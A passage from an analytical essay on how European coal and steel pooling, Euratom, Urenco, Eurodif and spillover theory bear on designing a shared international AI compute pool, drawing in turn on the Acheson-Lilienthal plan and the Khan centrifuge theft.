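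More than twenty years later the members did agree. A steel slump began in 1974, and prices within the Community fell by 40% in the first year. Governments first tried rescuing their own firms, which was expensive and did not work. From 1977 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's role, combined minimum prices with production quotas and offered aid to firms that cut capacity. Some Italian, French and German firms ignored the limits. In 1981 the Council declared a manifest crisis, and mandatory quotas then covered about 80% of steel products. West Germany, the only opponent, gave way in exchange for a plan to phase out state aid.

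Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why member governments accepted quotas in 1981 but not in 1959. By 1981 the governments agreed that demand would not recover, had tried the alternatives, and could blame the Commission for plant closures. The treaty was also nearing its end, so the Commission could not keep its extraordinary powers permanently. Even then, cheating on prices continued until market conditions removed the reason for it. The members accepted a binding limit once they all wanted to produce less, which is much more likely in a declining industry than in one where each expects to win.

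The Community was weak partly because of bad luck. Monnet had designed it for a scarcity that did not last. American coking coal became cheap and plentiful, transport costs fell, and France came to depend less on the Ruhr. The members therefore never learned whether West Germany would obey an order from the High Authority to give up coal it badly needed.

### Did the pool keep the peace?

Gillingham thinks poorly of the Community's economic results but credits the Schuman Plan with a great political achievement. In a passage that Alter and Steinberg quote, he argues that it ended the competition to dominate heavy industry, which had wrecked every large attempt to reorganise the continent since 1918. France stopped trying to hold back the Ruhr's industry, and West Germany accepted shared control in exchange for equal status. The two judgments are compatible because that bargain could hold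 even if many steelmakers lied about their prices.

But West Germany was in no position to attack anyone in 1950. It was half of a divided country, it had no army, and American, British and French troops were stationed on its soil. Gillingham writes that the United States determined how Germany would return to Europe, and how quickly. France belonged to NATO, the US-led military alliance, from 1949, and West Germany joined in 1955.

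French behaviour in those years suggests that the coal and steel pool alone reassured few people. In *Debating the Sources and Prospects of European Integration* (Krotz, Maher and colleagues, 2012), an exchange of letters among political scientists, Norrin Ripsman cites a poll from 1954, when the High Authority had been at work for two years. Of the French respondents with an opinion, 66% feared German rearmament in any form and another 28% would accept it only with safeguards. That August the French parliament rejected a joint European army that would have included German units. France agreed to German rearmament in the autumn, after securing a meaningful American commitment to European defence. In December it decided to build an atomic bomb. In the same exchange, Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine quote Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France as saying that the bomb would be "the main difference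 between France and Germany." The French also had the Soviet Union to think about, but a government convinced that war with Germany was materially impossible would hardly have talked this way.

French opinion of West Germany improved. In 1956 almost three quarters of those surveyed had a negative view of it, but by 1964, 58% had a positive view and only 11% a negative one. By 1972 more than 85% of those with an opinion thought Germany was no longer a threat. The polls asked different questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but the shift is too large to doubt. Ripsman attributes it to democracy in West Germany, to European institutions and, to a lesser extent, to economic integration. The coal and steel pool was part of this, but much of the improvement came while the High Authority was losing influence, so NATO, prosperity and the wider European Economic Community, which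 began in 1958, look more important.

The historian Alan Milward doubted that peace was the Community's main purpose. *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration* (Moravcsik, 2013) summarises his argument that Monnet supported the Schuman Plan chiefly to protect his own modernisation plan, and with it France's coal supply. Milward saw European integration as a way for governments to preserve the nation-state. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) likewise traces the Community to ordinary political bargains, in which France was determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry.

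Milward's evidence about the negotiators' motives is strong, and the treaty's long passages on prices, supplies and investment fit it well. But it only partly weakens the claim that the Community helped keep the peace, because the treaty could remove a reason for conflict even if its negotiators were mostly thinking about steel output. France had sent troops into the Ruhr in 1923 to collect unpaid reparations, partly in coal. The treaty gave French mills a legal right to buy that coal, which removed one reason to send troops again.

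In *Europe United*, Sebastian Rosato (2010) argues that France and West Germany built the European Community to balance against the Soviet Union and one another. In *Europe's Troubles*, Rosato (2011) stresses the Soviet Union's overwhelming power. He reasons that military strength rests on economic strength, that no western European country could match the Soviet Union alone, and that all of them feared an American withdrawal. In his view, ordinary cooperation would not have been efficient enough, so they set out to build a single economy under a central authority. If he is right, the pool did less to resolve the rivalry between France and Germany than to subordinate it to the larger one with the Soviet Union.

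Rosato accepts that fear of Germany shaped the agreement, since France made sure that the two countries had an equal say. He denies that this fear made France choose integration, arguing that France could have contained Germany through a punitive treaty or international control of the Ruhr without surrendering any sovereignty. This is the weakest step in his argument, because international control of the Ruhr already existed and the United States was about to end it.

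Ulrich Krotz and Richard Maher raise another difficulty for Rosato's argument. Foreign policy and defence, where integration would have done most to counter Soviet power, stayed almost entirely national. "Balancing the Soviet Union with coal, common market regulations, and cows?" they ask, alluding to farm subsidies with the cows. Rosato replies that coal and steel were key to military power, and that France could safely keep control of its army for as long as the Americans stayed. He has more trouble explaining why the Soviet Union's former opponents adopted a common currency in the 1990s, after it had gone. He attributes this to earlier plans and years of prosperity, which comes close to conceding that economic motives can sustain integration without an enemy.

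In his reply to Rosato's *Europe United*, Moravcsik agrees that the Soviet threat and fear of Germany both influenced the Community, and says that few scholars have ever denied it. He objects to treating the balance of power as the whole explanation, when most historians now put economic interests ahead of geopolitics. Most of the reply concerns Rosato's evidence. Moravcsik accuses him of choosing sources to suit the argument and of leaving out Milward's main book on the period. He also checked several dozen citations that looked suspicious and found nearly half of them seriously misrepresented. The error rate for the whole book is probably lower, and Moravcsik was defending his own work, which Rosato had attacked. His most detailed examples concern the negotiations over the European Economic Community, not coal and steel. Still, leaving out Milward is a serious gap in any account of 1950,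 and Moravcsik's mixture of causes fits the record better than any single cause.

Several conditions in western Europe after 1950 would probably each have been enough to prevent a Franco-German war, including the American military presence and perhaps the Soviet threat. Peace would most likely have come without the pool, so seventy years of it is very weak evidence of the pool's effect. Measuring that effect would require a similar pool between rivals with no common protector and no common enemy, a situation the Community was never in.

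The pool probably helped France to accept Germany's recovery, and the evidence is better on this narrower point than on whether it ended the rivalry. It gave France a legal say over the Ruhr just as the occupation's controls were ending, and Alter and Steinberg, who are otherwise dismissive of the Community, judge that this assurance remained politically important. The treaty also shows that governments will sometimes open a war industry to foreign inspectors and majority decisions, even alongside a country they were fighting six years earlier. However, West Germany gained authority by joining, because it exchanged foreign control of its industry for shared control, whereas a fully sovereign country would have had to give up some authority.

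## What happened when states shared ownership of nuclear fuel and enrichment plants?

Governments went further with nuclear energy than with the Coal and Steel Community, which left mines and mills with their owners. In 1946 the United States proposed that a world body should own every dangerous nuclear plant. In 1957 six European states agreed that a common institution would legally own their nuclear fuel, and in the 1970s two groups of states built enrichment plants together. The American plan was never adopted, but the European arrangements ran for decades and are the closest thing to a trial of joint ownership for a technology with both civil and military uses.

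Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs need the same kinds of material. One is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily and which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. An enrichment plant raises that share to 3% to 5% for most power stations, or to about 90% for a bomb. The other is plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. A country that can enrich uranium for civil use, or extract plutonium from used fuel, has therefore done much of the work of making a bomb, even if it doesn't want one.

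### A world monopoly on dangerous work

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its advisers expected it to lose that lead within five to twenty years. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, how the world might control the technology. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The result is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

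In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that it would not work to ban the bomb, let each country run its own nuclear plants, and send inspectors. Civil and military programmes share most of their steps, so an inspector at a uranium mine or a reactor would have to judge what the owner intended to do with the product. One enrichment plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want a job policing other scientists, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new methods.

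Rivalry between countries was the main difficulty. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and repeated inspections would sustain that suspicion. Barnard and colleagues thought no inspectorate could withstand that pressure while competing states ran the plants.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and operate all dangerous nuclear facilities. It alone would mine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium and study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and generate some nuclear power. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

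Inspectors would still be needed, but the monopoly would make their work much easier. The consultants wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." If a country opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Inspectors cannot easily tell what a large cluster of chips is computing, but they would not need to know if only a common body were allowed to run clusters above a certain size.

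Barnard and colleagues did not expect legal ownership to stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil, where any international guard would be a token. They wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those within its borders, the others would have similar ones within theirs. This meant building dangerous plants in countries that had none. It would have given the Soviet Union some protection against the United States, where all the large plants then stood, but it would also have helped any host that later broke the agreement to build a bomb sooner.

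The consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may run their own enrichment plants if they accept inspectors. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than have the industry to build them. Inspectors have sometimes failed, as when Iraq hid a weapons programme from them in the 1980s, and American security guarantees also gave many countries a reason not to want a bomb. Still, the record suggests that inspecting national plants can do a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at least when most governments are not desperate to cheat.

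### Who gives up what first

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as American representative, presented an altered version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he went much further than the consultants had by adding automatic punishment for violators. He also wanted to deny the great powers a veto over punishments.

The United States offered to destroy its bombs, but only in stages, after each part of the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote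 had little effect without Soviet support, and the Department of Energy considers the plan dead by early 1947.

Baruch handled the talks badly. TIME reported then that he treated suggested changes as an outrage and gave the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, three days to agree. The magazine also called his insistence on punishment unrealistic, since a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished for it. The veto mattered less than Baruch believed, because no UN vote could have forced a great power to accept a penalty.

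The order of the steps was a harder problem than Baruch's manner. During the transition, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to geologists and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Americans had a smaller worry about what they would give up early. Acheson's committee estimated, in its covering letter to the report, that the first release of information might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. Barnard and colleagues left the schedule to the negotiators because they argued that it would decide whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work once in force. That was a reasonable way to divide the problem, but the plan failed over the schedule.

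A better schedule might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb as fast as it could and might have refused any offer that left it behind in the meantime. It tested its first bomb in 1949. An agreement between the United States and China to pool compute would face the same difficulty, since the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute. Either the leader must give up its advantage before it can be sure the other side will comply, or the follower must accept inspection and limits while it is still behind.

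### An owner with few rights

The six members of the Coal and Steel Community set up the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which began work in 1958. Its founding treaty, still in force with amendments as the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), makes the Community the owner of what it calls special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty divides the rights in that material as follows:

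- Title. Under Article 86, the Community owns the special fissile material that its members produce or import, provided that Euratom's safeguards apply to it.
- Use. Under Article 87, whoever properly holds the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the rules on safeguards, supply and safety.
- Profit and loss. If the material's value changes, the holder gains or loses under Article 89. The Community does not.
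- Trade. Under Article 52, a Supply Agency has the first option to buy material produced in the Community and the sole right to sign supply contracts.
- Defence. Under Article 84, safeguards do not cover material that is being processed for military needs or that sits in a military establishment afterwards.

The Community's ownership does not let it choose who uses the material, object to how they use it or gain when its value rises. Articles 84 and 86 together limit that ownership further. The Community owns only material under safeguards, and safeguards do not apply inside weapons plants, so it does not own the material there, where other countries would most want its ownership to matter.

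Article 61 limits the Supply Agency's ability to use its monopoly on buying and selling to deny a project fuel. The agency must meet every order unless a legal or physical obstacle prevents it, and in a shortage it normally shares supplies in proportion to orders. It may not discriminate between users because of what they plan to do with the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier.

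That last exception mattered in practice because the United States sold enriched uranium to Euratom's members on condition that they did not use it for weapons, and kept strict controls on it. The United States could therefore forbid by contract a military use that the Community could not forbid as legal owner. Similarly, a supplier of AI chips could have more control over their use than a joint body that merely held legal title to them.

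The Agency also had trouble making members use it. Brush, in *Permanence of Powers* (1973), calls it a secondary institution because the European Commission could give it orders and veto its decisions. The ministers were supposed to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, but did neither. France decided that the rules had lapsed at the end of 1964. The European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971) lists deals that the French Atomic Energy Commission then made without the Agency, including imports of plutonium from Canada and Italy and more than 3.5 tonnes of enriched uranium from West Germany. France argued that this made no practical difference because the other members' compliance had been "purely formal" from the start.

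The Court ruled against France in December 1971. It held that members could not take back powers they had given the Community unless the treaty expressly let them. By then France had been ignoring the rules for about six years. France's remark about the other members was convenient for its case, but it had some basis. West Germany had also objected to a public authority managing supply and had refused to pay Euratom's prices, which were well above world market prices.

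The Euratom Supply Agency still exists, mainly to secure a supply of nuclear fuel for European users, but it has not made Europe independent of foreign suppliers. S&P Global, citing the Agency's figures, reported that deliveries of Russian enrichment services to the European Union rose from 2.45 million units in 2024 to 2.735 million in the next year's data, though Russia's market share fell. Article 65 lets the Agency choose where fuel comes from only if the user gets terms at least as good as those in its order, which limits the Agency's power to move customers away from a cheap supplier.

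### France's bomb and America's prices

CVCE's *The causes of the failure* says the French government hoped to use Euratom to monitor West Germany's nuclear programme and have the other members help pay for France's, while remaining free to build weapons. The other five members mostly wanted affordable electricity.

France tested its first bomb in February 1960. CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom* notes that the French parliament passed a law that December to fund a nuclear strike force. Euratom's legal ownership of fissile material and its inspections did not prevent this, because Article 84 had exempted military material from the start. Euratom therefore had no control over the only weapons programme among its founding members, but France would probably not have signed the treaty without the exemption.

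An enrichment plant might have tied the members together more closely than any clause about legal ownership. CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant* reports that France raised the idea with its partners in July 1955. The French nuclear budget was then four times that of the other five combined, but the plant would cost an estimated 50 billion francs, take five to seven years to start up and use huge amounts of electricity. In November 1955, experts from all six countries agreed that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium.

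In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for research reactors and civil power stations abroad, partly to dissuade the six from building an enrichment plant. The American price was less than half the estimated cost of European fuel. By May 1957 only France still wanted to start building. The others expected American prices to fall further, and some of their reluctance was political, since a European plant could also have made uranium for bombs. France later built its own military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte.

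The five made a sensible commercial choice. They got cheap fuel and avoided building a very expensive factory, and in exchange they accepted that they would depend on the United States. A group of middle-sized countries that set out to build a common AI cluster could easily face a similar offer. If an American company rented them better chips for less money, each finance ministry would have a reason to accept, and the American government would keep its influence over how they used the chips.

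The members also had a long quarrel over research. Unlike the High Authority, which had its own levy, Euratom depended on national contributions. Each member expected to get back roughly what it had paid in, through contracts and laboratories. According to CVCE, this principle of "fair return" split the Joint Research Centre among sites in Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany. The members also kept their national programmes and duplicated each other's work. Étienne Hirsch, the French president of Euratom's Commission, wanted it to have real power over nuclear development. He offended President de Gaulle, and France did not renew his term in 1962.

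*Rethinking Nuclear Integration* dates Euratom's crisis to 1965 and its stagnation to 1967–1969. Euratom had originally aimed to build a European nuclear industry that could compete with foreign powers, but after this period it set that aim aside and concentrated on research, including fusion research.

### Inspectors and a fusion machine

Euratom did better at inspection. Anyone who runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic design to the Commission and keep records of the material in it. The Commission's inspectors may enter at any time, see any relevant data and question anyone who handles the material. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the Court for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself. Its penalties range from a warning to taking the material away, and include putting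 a company under outside management for up to four months.

These are intrusive powers for an international body, and Euratom's members have been subject to them since the early years of the Community. France is the only member that joined without nuclear weapons and later built them. The safeguards deserve some of the credit, although American protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also discouraged members from building weapons. The inspectors check only that material goes to the use its holder declared, which need not be peaceful.

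The Community did not need to own the fuel to inspect it. The inspectors' rights come from separate articles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does similar work around the world without owning what it inspects. Euratom's members got most of their reassurance from access and records, and very little from ownership. This is probably the most useful lesson in Euratom's history for anyone designing a compute pool.

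Euratom's other success was the Joint European Torus (JET), a large experimental device in England for nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. After arguing for about two years over which country should host it, its members set it up in 1978 as a Joint Undertaking, a form of shared company that the Euratom treaty provides for. JET started up in 1983, set several world records for fusion energy and ran until the end of 2023, almost four years after Britain left Euratom.

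Fusion was well suited to sharing. A single country would have struggled to pay for a machine the size of JET, and nobody expected to sell fusion power or make a weapon with it soon, so members lost little by letting their partners see the results. Fission was different because every member wanted to protect its reactor companies, and France was developing a bomb. Frontier AI is closer to fission, because its developers already earn large revenues from their models and governments already see military uses for them.

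### Two ways to share an enrichment plant

Euratom's members never built the common plant that France wanted in the 1950s, but smaller groups of countries later built their own. Britain, which was then outside Euratom, founded Urenco with West Germany and the Netherlands under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. France led Eurodif, which began in 1973.

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Partners in the 1970s | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, each with a right to an equal stake | France 28%, Italy 25%, Belgium and Spain 11% each, and 25% for Sofidif, a company 60% French and 40% Iranian |
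| First plants | Capenhurst in England and Almelo | One plant in France |
| Access to the technology | All three partners | France only |
| Legal basis | A treaty, under a committee of the three governments | French national law |

Urenco uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so the operator passes it through a long series of them. Centrifuge plants use far less electricity and are much easier to hide than the older diffusion plants, which push the gas through porous barriers.

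The Treaty of Almelo, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each of its three governments a veto. A Joint Committee with one vote per country must decide unanimously where to put major plants, what equipment to export and whether to share the technology with outsiders. The governments also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them, and not to let their joint company make weapons-grade uranium.

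Unlike the coal and steel treaty, Article III bars the governments from exploiting the centrifuge commercially except through the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. Urenco therefore replaced three national projects with one, the kind of merger that can slow a race. But the three partners were friends facing much larger American competition, and they merged to compete better. The treaty lists a "competitive position in relation to other sources of enriched uranium" among the aims of their joint research.

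Any partner could have left after ten years by giving a year's notice, but none has. Urenco now has plants in four countries and reported orders worth €21.3 billion at the end of 2025, some running into the 2040s. France also came to want the technology, and under a later treaty the French company Areva joined Urenco in a venture to develop centrifuges.

Urenco's success probably owes a lot to its modest purpose. It makes a product customers want, it has few partners, and no government can be outvoted on a matter it cares about. The unanimity rule works well in a company whose owners want roughly the same thing, but it would be a serious weakness in a body meant to restrain its own members, because the member that needed restraining could block the decision.

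### The engineer from Almelo

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he visited the advanced enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. In 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch, so he was reading designs from the German partner's laboratories.

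Dutch officials had warnings about Khan. Dawn quotes Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975, as saying that he received information that year that Khan was stealing secrets, and that the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could follow him. His account needs some caution because he was speaking decades later about a decision that embarrassed his government. Khan went to Pakistan on holiday in 1975 and did not come back.

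The Netherlands did not investigate properly until 1979. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the official inquiry, which could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data but found it plausible that Pakistan had gained the knowledge through him. In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because prosecutors had not served the summons correctly.

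Britain seems to have learned of the breach late. Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record, shows that an MP asked why the Dutch had said nothing for four years after learning of it. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry was looking at how far officials had understood what Khan was doing. The Dutch government later said it deeply regretted the affair. Whatever the exact delay, the treaty's common security rules had not ensured that a partner whose secrets were at risk would be told promptly.

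The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes how Pakistan used the stolen Dutch, German and British technology in its weapons programme and then helped Iran with centrifuges. Iran's programme remained largely secret until 2002. American officials had seen the risk early, when a study found that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

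National projects also leak, as the American bomb programme did to Soviet spies. But sharing made the problem worse at Almelo because it put each country's designs within reach of the others' contractors, and one careless firm could expose them. Khan also had to spend years finding parts and building a factory before he could use the drawings. A thief of AI model weights would mostly avoid that delay.

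### Iran's share of a French plant

Eurodif kept its technology away from most of its owners. France ran the plant, and the partners paid for it and bought its enriched uranium. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that partners who take no part in operating a plant have little chance to copy it or divert its uranium. France, as the host, already had nuclear weapons, so it had no need to misuse the plant to get them.

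Iran joined Eurodif under the Shah. In 1974 it lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled it to buy 10% of the output. It also owned about 10% of Eurodif through its 40% share of Sofidif, which owned a quarter of the company. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future enrichment.

The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, and Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. The French side also went to court to freeze the loan repayments, in *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*. The two countries settled in 1991, and Iran received a total of $1.6 billion.

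By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements they gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran was still entitled to dividends, but France blocked those in 2007 to comply with UN sanctions.

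Iran cites this dispute as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it needs its own enrichment plants, but omits that it broke the contract first. It had also begun buying centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, well before the final refusal, so Eurodif was at most one of several causes of its enrichment programme. France had a defensible legal case, and many people would think it was right to withhold enriched uranium from a government it distrusted. For a prospective partner in any shared plant, though, who was right matters less than who could decide. The plant stood in France, under French law, and Iran had nothing comparable to withhold in return.

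Eurodif served its customers other than Iran well and supplied fuel to almost 100 reactors. Owning shares in a foreign plant worked well for Belgium, Italy and Spain, which stayed on good terms with France. Iran's shares gave it little protection once its relations with France broke down, which is when a partner in a pool shared by rivals would most need protection.

Urenco's partners had more protection, because there was more than one plant and they all knew how to build centrifuges. Hansard (1969) records the plan to divide the first capacity between Capenhurst and Almelo. This was a small version of the balance Barnard and colleagues had wanted. Sharing the knowledge made the partners more secure against each other, but it also gave Khan an opportunity to steal it. A compute pool would face a similar choice. Members who only rented time in one country's data centre would depend on that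 country's goodwill. If each member held chips and a copy of the weights, it could carry on without that country, but there would be more places to steal from.

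## Does cooperation in one industry spread to others?

Schuman presented the coal and steel pool as a first step towards a European federation, and Monnet expected other sectors to follow. If cooperation spreads this way, even a weak compute pool could be worth having, because countries might start with one shared data centre and later agree on joint safety tests or a common limit on training runs. Otherwise, the pool's value would be limited to what its members agree to at the start.

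Political scientists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly using European evidence. Neofunctionalists think cooperation in one sector creates pressure for cooperation in others, while intergovernmentalists think governments decide every step and stop when the next one doesn't suit them.

### How cooperation is supposed to spread

Haas founded neofunctionalism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the Coal and Steel Community's early years. Rosamond's *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (2005) quotes Haas's definition of political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries come to "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities" to a new centre that has, or demands, authority over their states. Leon Lindberg, who studied the Common Market, gave a more cautious version in 1963. Niemann and Schmitter point out in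 *Neofunctionalism* (2009) that Lindberg thought expectations and activities would move to the new centre, but he did not include loyalties or name an end point.

Haas and Lindberg described several pressures towards further integration, which later writers sorted into three kinds of spillover:

- Functional spillover happens when one integrated sector cannot work properly until a related one joins it. In Lindberg's words, the original goal "can be assured only by taking further actions", which then create a need for more. Abolishing tariffs on coal achieves little, for example, if railways charge extra to carry foreign coal, so a common coal market creates pressure for a common transport policy.
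- Political spillover happens when firms, unions, parties and officials see that a common institution now makes decisions they care about. They take their demands there and, if they benefit, ask for more integration. Haas concentrated on interest groups. Lindberg paid more attention to the thousands of national officials who met in European committees and got used to solving problems together.
- Cultivated spillover is the work of the common institution's own staff. They broker package deals in which each government gives something up and gains something else, and they use these deals to widen their own role.

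Haas at first thought cooperation would spread more or less automatically. He predicted a European political community before the end of the Common Market's twelve-year transitional period. That period ended in 1969 without one. Neofunctionalists had stopped predicting an end state by the early 1960s, so judging the whole theory by that forecast is a little unfair.

### The conditions Haas thought necessary

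Haas soon asked whether other regions could copy Europe, in *International Integration* (1961). He and his colleagues came to think that spillover needed particular surroundings. Rosamond's account of their work includes these conditions:

- pluralist societies, with strong interest groups and parties that press their own demands
- industrialised economies that already depend on each other
- leaders who compete for power under the rules of a constitutional democracy
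- similar ideologies among the members
- a bureaucratic style of decision-making, and an ability to adapt in a crisis
- a common institution with real authority and a task that tends to expand.

Haas also assumed that members had interests they could bargain over. Governments can trade a concession on steel for one on farming when they mainly want prosperity, because both sides can come out ahead. They have much less to trade when each mainly wants to be stronger than the others.

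*Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) adds conditions that researchers noticed when they applied the theory outside western Europe. In Europe, people could organise across borders as well as within them. The gains from integration were spread out and went to different members at different times. Another organisation handled the region's external security. European governments also trusted one another not to use force, so they worried less about who gained most.

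Haas counted Latin America as a success for the theory, because he and Schmitter had predicted that integration would not readily happen there. That is some evidence for the conditions, but a prediction that little will happen is fairly easy to get right. The political scientist Joseph Nye suspected that neofunctionalists had found something real that existed only in Europe. A compute pool that included countries outside Europe would therefore rely on a mechanism with one good example.

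### The army, the market and the empty chair

The French government tried to extend the coal and steel method to defence almost immediately. In October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army, and the six members of the coal and steel pool signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. The French National Assembly rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954 by voting 319 to 264 for a motion that cut off the debate.

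This defeat is weaker evidence against Haas than it looks. Selling coal across a border does not require a common army, so functional spillover would not have predicted one. Pleven also made his proposal before the coal and steel treaty existed, in response to the Korean War and American demands for German troops. The vote does count against the broader hope that working together in one industry soon produces enough trust to share control of weapons. West Germany joined NATO instead, which helped the six by letting them integrate their economies while an American-led alliance handled defence.

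Functional spillover is a poor explanation of the Common Market, although this case looks more like a success for the theory. The six signed the treaties creating the Common Market and Euratom in March 1957, less than six years after the coal and steel treaty, and Niemann and Schmitter describe both as cases of spillover. But the coal and steel treaty had changed trade so little that it seems unlikely to have created a pressing need to integrate the rest of the economy. The main push for a general market came from the Dutch government, which wanted lower tariffs across the economy and doubted the sector-by-sector approach. Monnet was keener on atomic energy than on a general market.

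The evidence for political spillover is stronger. The German Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty and then voted for the treaties of 1957. The six governments also reused the Community's design, with an independent executive, a council of ministers, an assembly and a court. The coal and steel pool probably made the Common Market easier to agree on, even if it did not make such a market necessary.

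For a few years after that, events went roughly as Haas expected. The members cut tariffs ahead of schedule and made progress on a common farm policy. France wanted secure funding for that policy, and in 1965 the European Commission, the Common Market's executive, offered it in a package with an independent income for the Community and more budgetary power for the European Parliament. This was cultivated spillover almost exactly as neofunctionalists described it, but President de Gaulle rejected the package. From July, France stopped sending ministers to the Council, in what is known as the empty chair crisis.

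De Gaulle also objected to majority voting, which was due to cover more subjects from January 1966. France returned that month after the six members agreed to seek unanimity when a member had very important interests at stake. France interpreted this as a veto, and governments often behaved as if they had one. A compute authority that used its control of chips to gain wider powers could provoke the same reaction from the member it needed most.

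### Governments in control

Hoffmann's *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966), written just after the empty chair crisis, is the best-known attack on neofunctionalism. Hoffmann separated low politics, such as tariffs and technical standards, from high politics, where a government thinks vital national interests are at stake. Governments will make trades in low politics because a gain in one place can balance a loss in another. Hoffmann denied that this works in high politics, writing that "on vital issues, losses are not compensated by gains on other issues" (quoted in IDebate's *Neo-functionalism explains the integration of the European Union*). He also expected outside pressure to divide the members, since each would respond to it differently.

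Haas accepted part of this. In 1968, in a new preface to his book, he regretted neglecting national feeling and the outside world. He also argued that the Community had started without a "dramatic actor" like de Gaulle, and that no nation's idea of itself is fixed. Later neofunctionalists replied that neither de Gaulle nor Margaret Thatcher had stopped the common institutions from gaining powers in the long run.

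They were right about the long run. From the mid-1980s the members built a single market, which Niemann and Schmitter use for their clearest example of functional spillover. Governments wanted people to cross internal borders without checks. But someone admitted by one country could then travel to all the others, so each government had a stake in how the rest guarded their external borders and issued visas. Governments also feared that asylum seekers refused in one country would apply in the next. Border control is close to the core of what a state does, yet the members began to make common policy on it because travel without internal checks depended on it. Many of them later gave up their national currencies too. Hoffmann's line between high and low politics can therefore move, although armies remain under national control.

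But if every setback is temporary, as the long-run reply holds, no event can count against the theory. Schmitter's later version adds several other possible outcomes. Governments can set up separate intergovernmental bodies ("spill-around"), give an institution more authority over the same task ("build-up"), carry on without changing anything ("muddle-about") or withdraw from commitments ("spill-back"). This version is more realistic than automatic spillover but much less useful as a forecast.

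Haas declared his theory obsolescent in the mid-1970s, when growth had slowed and governments were turning defensive. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) names three assumptions that no longer fitted what governments did. Integration theorists had assumed that the process would end in a definable set of institutions, that governments would make decisions in small, separate steps, and that a member forced to choose between its regional partners and outsiders would favour its partners. Euratom's members had already contradicted the last assumption when five of them preferred cheap American uranium to a European enrichment plant. Late in life, Haas decided that revised versions of the theory had made it "no longer obsolescent".

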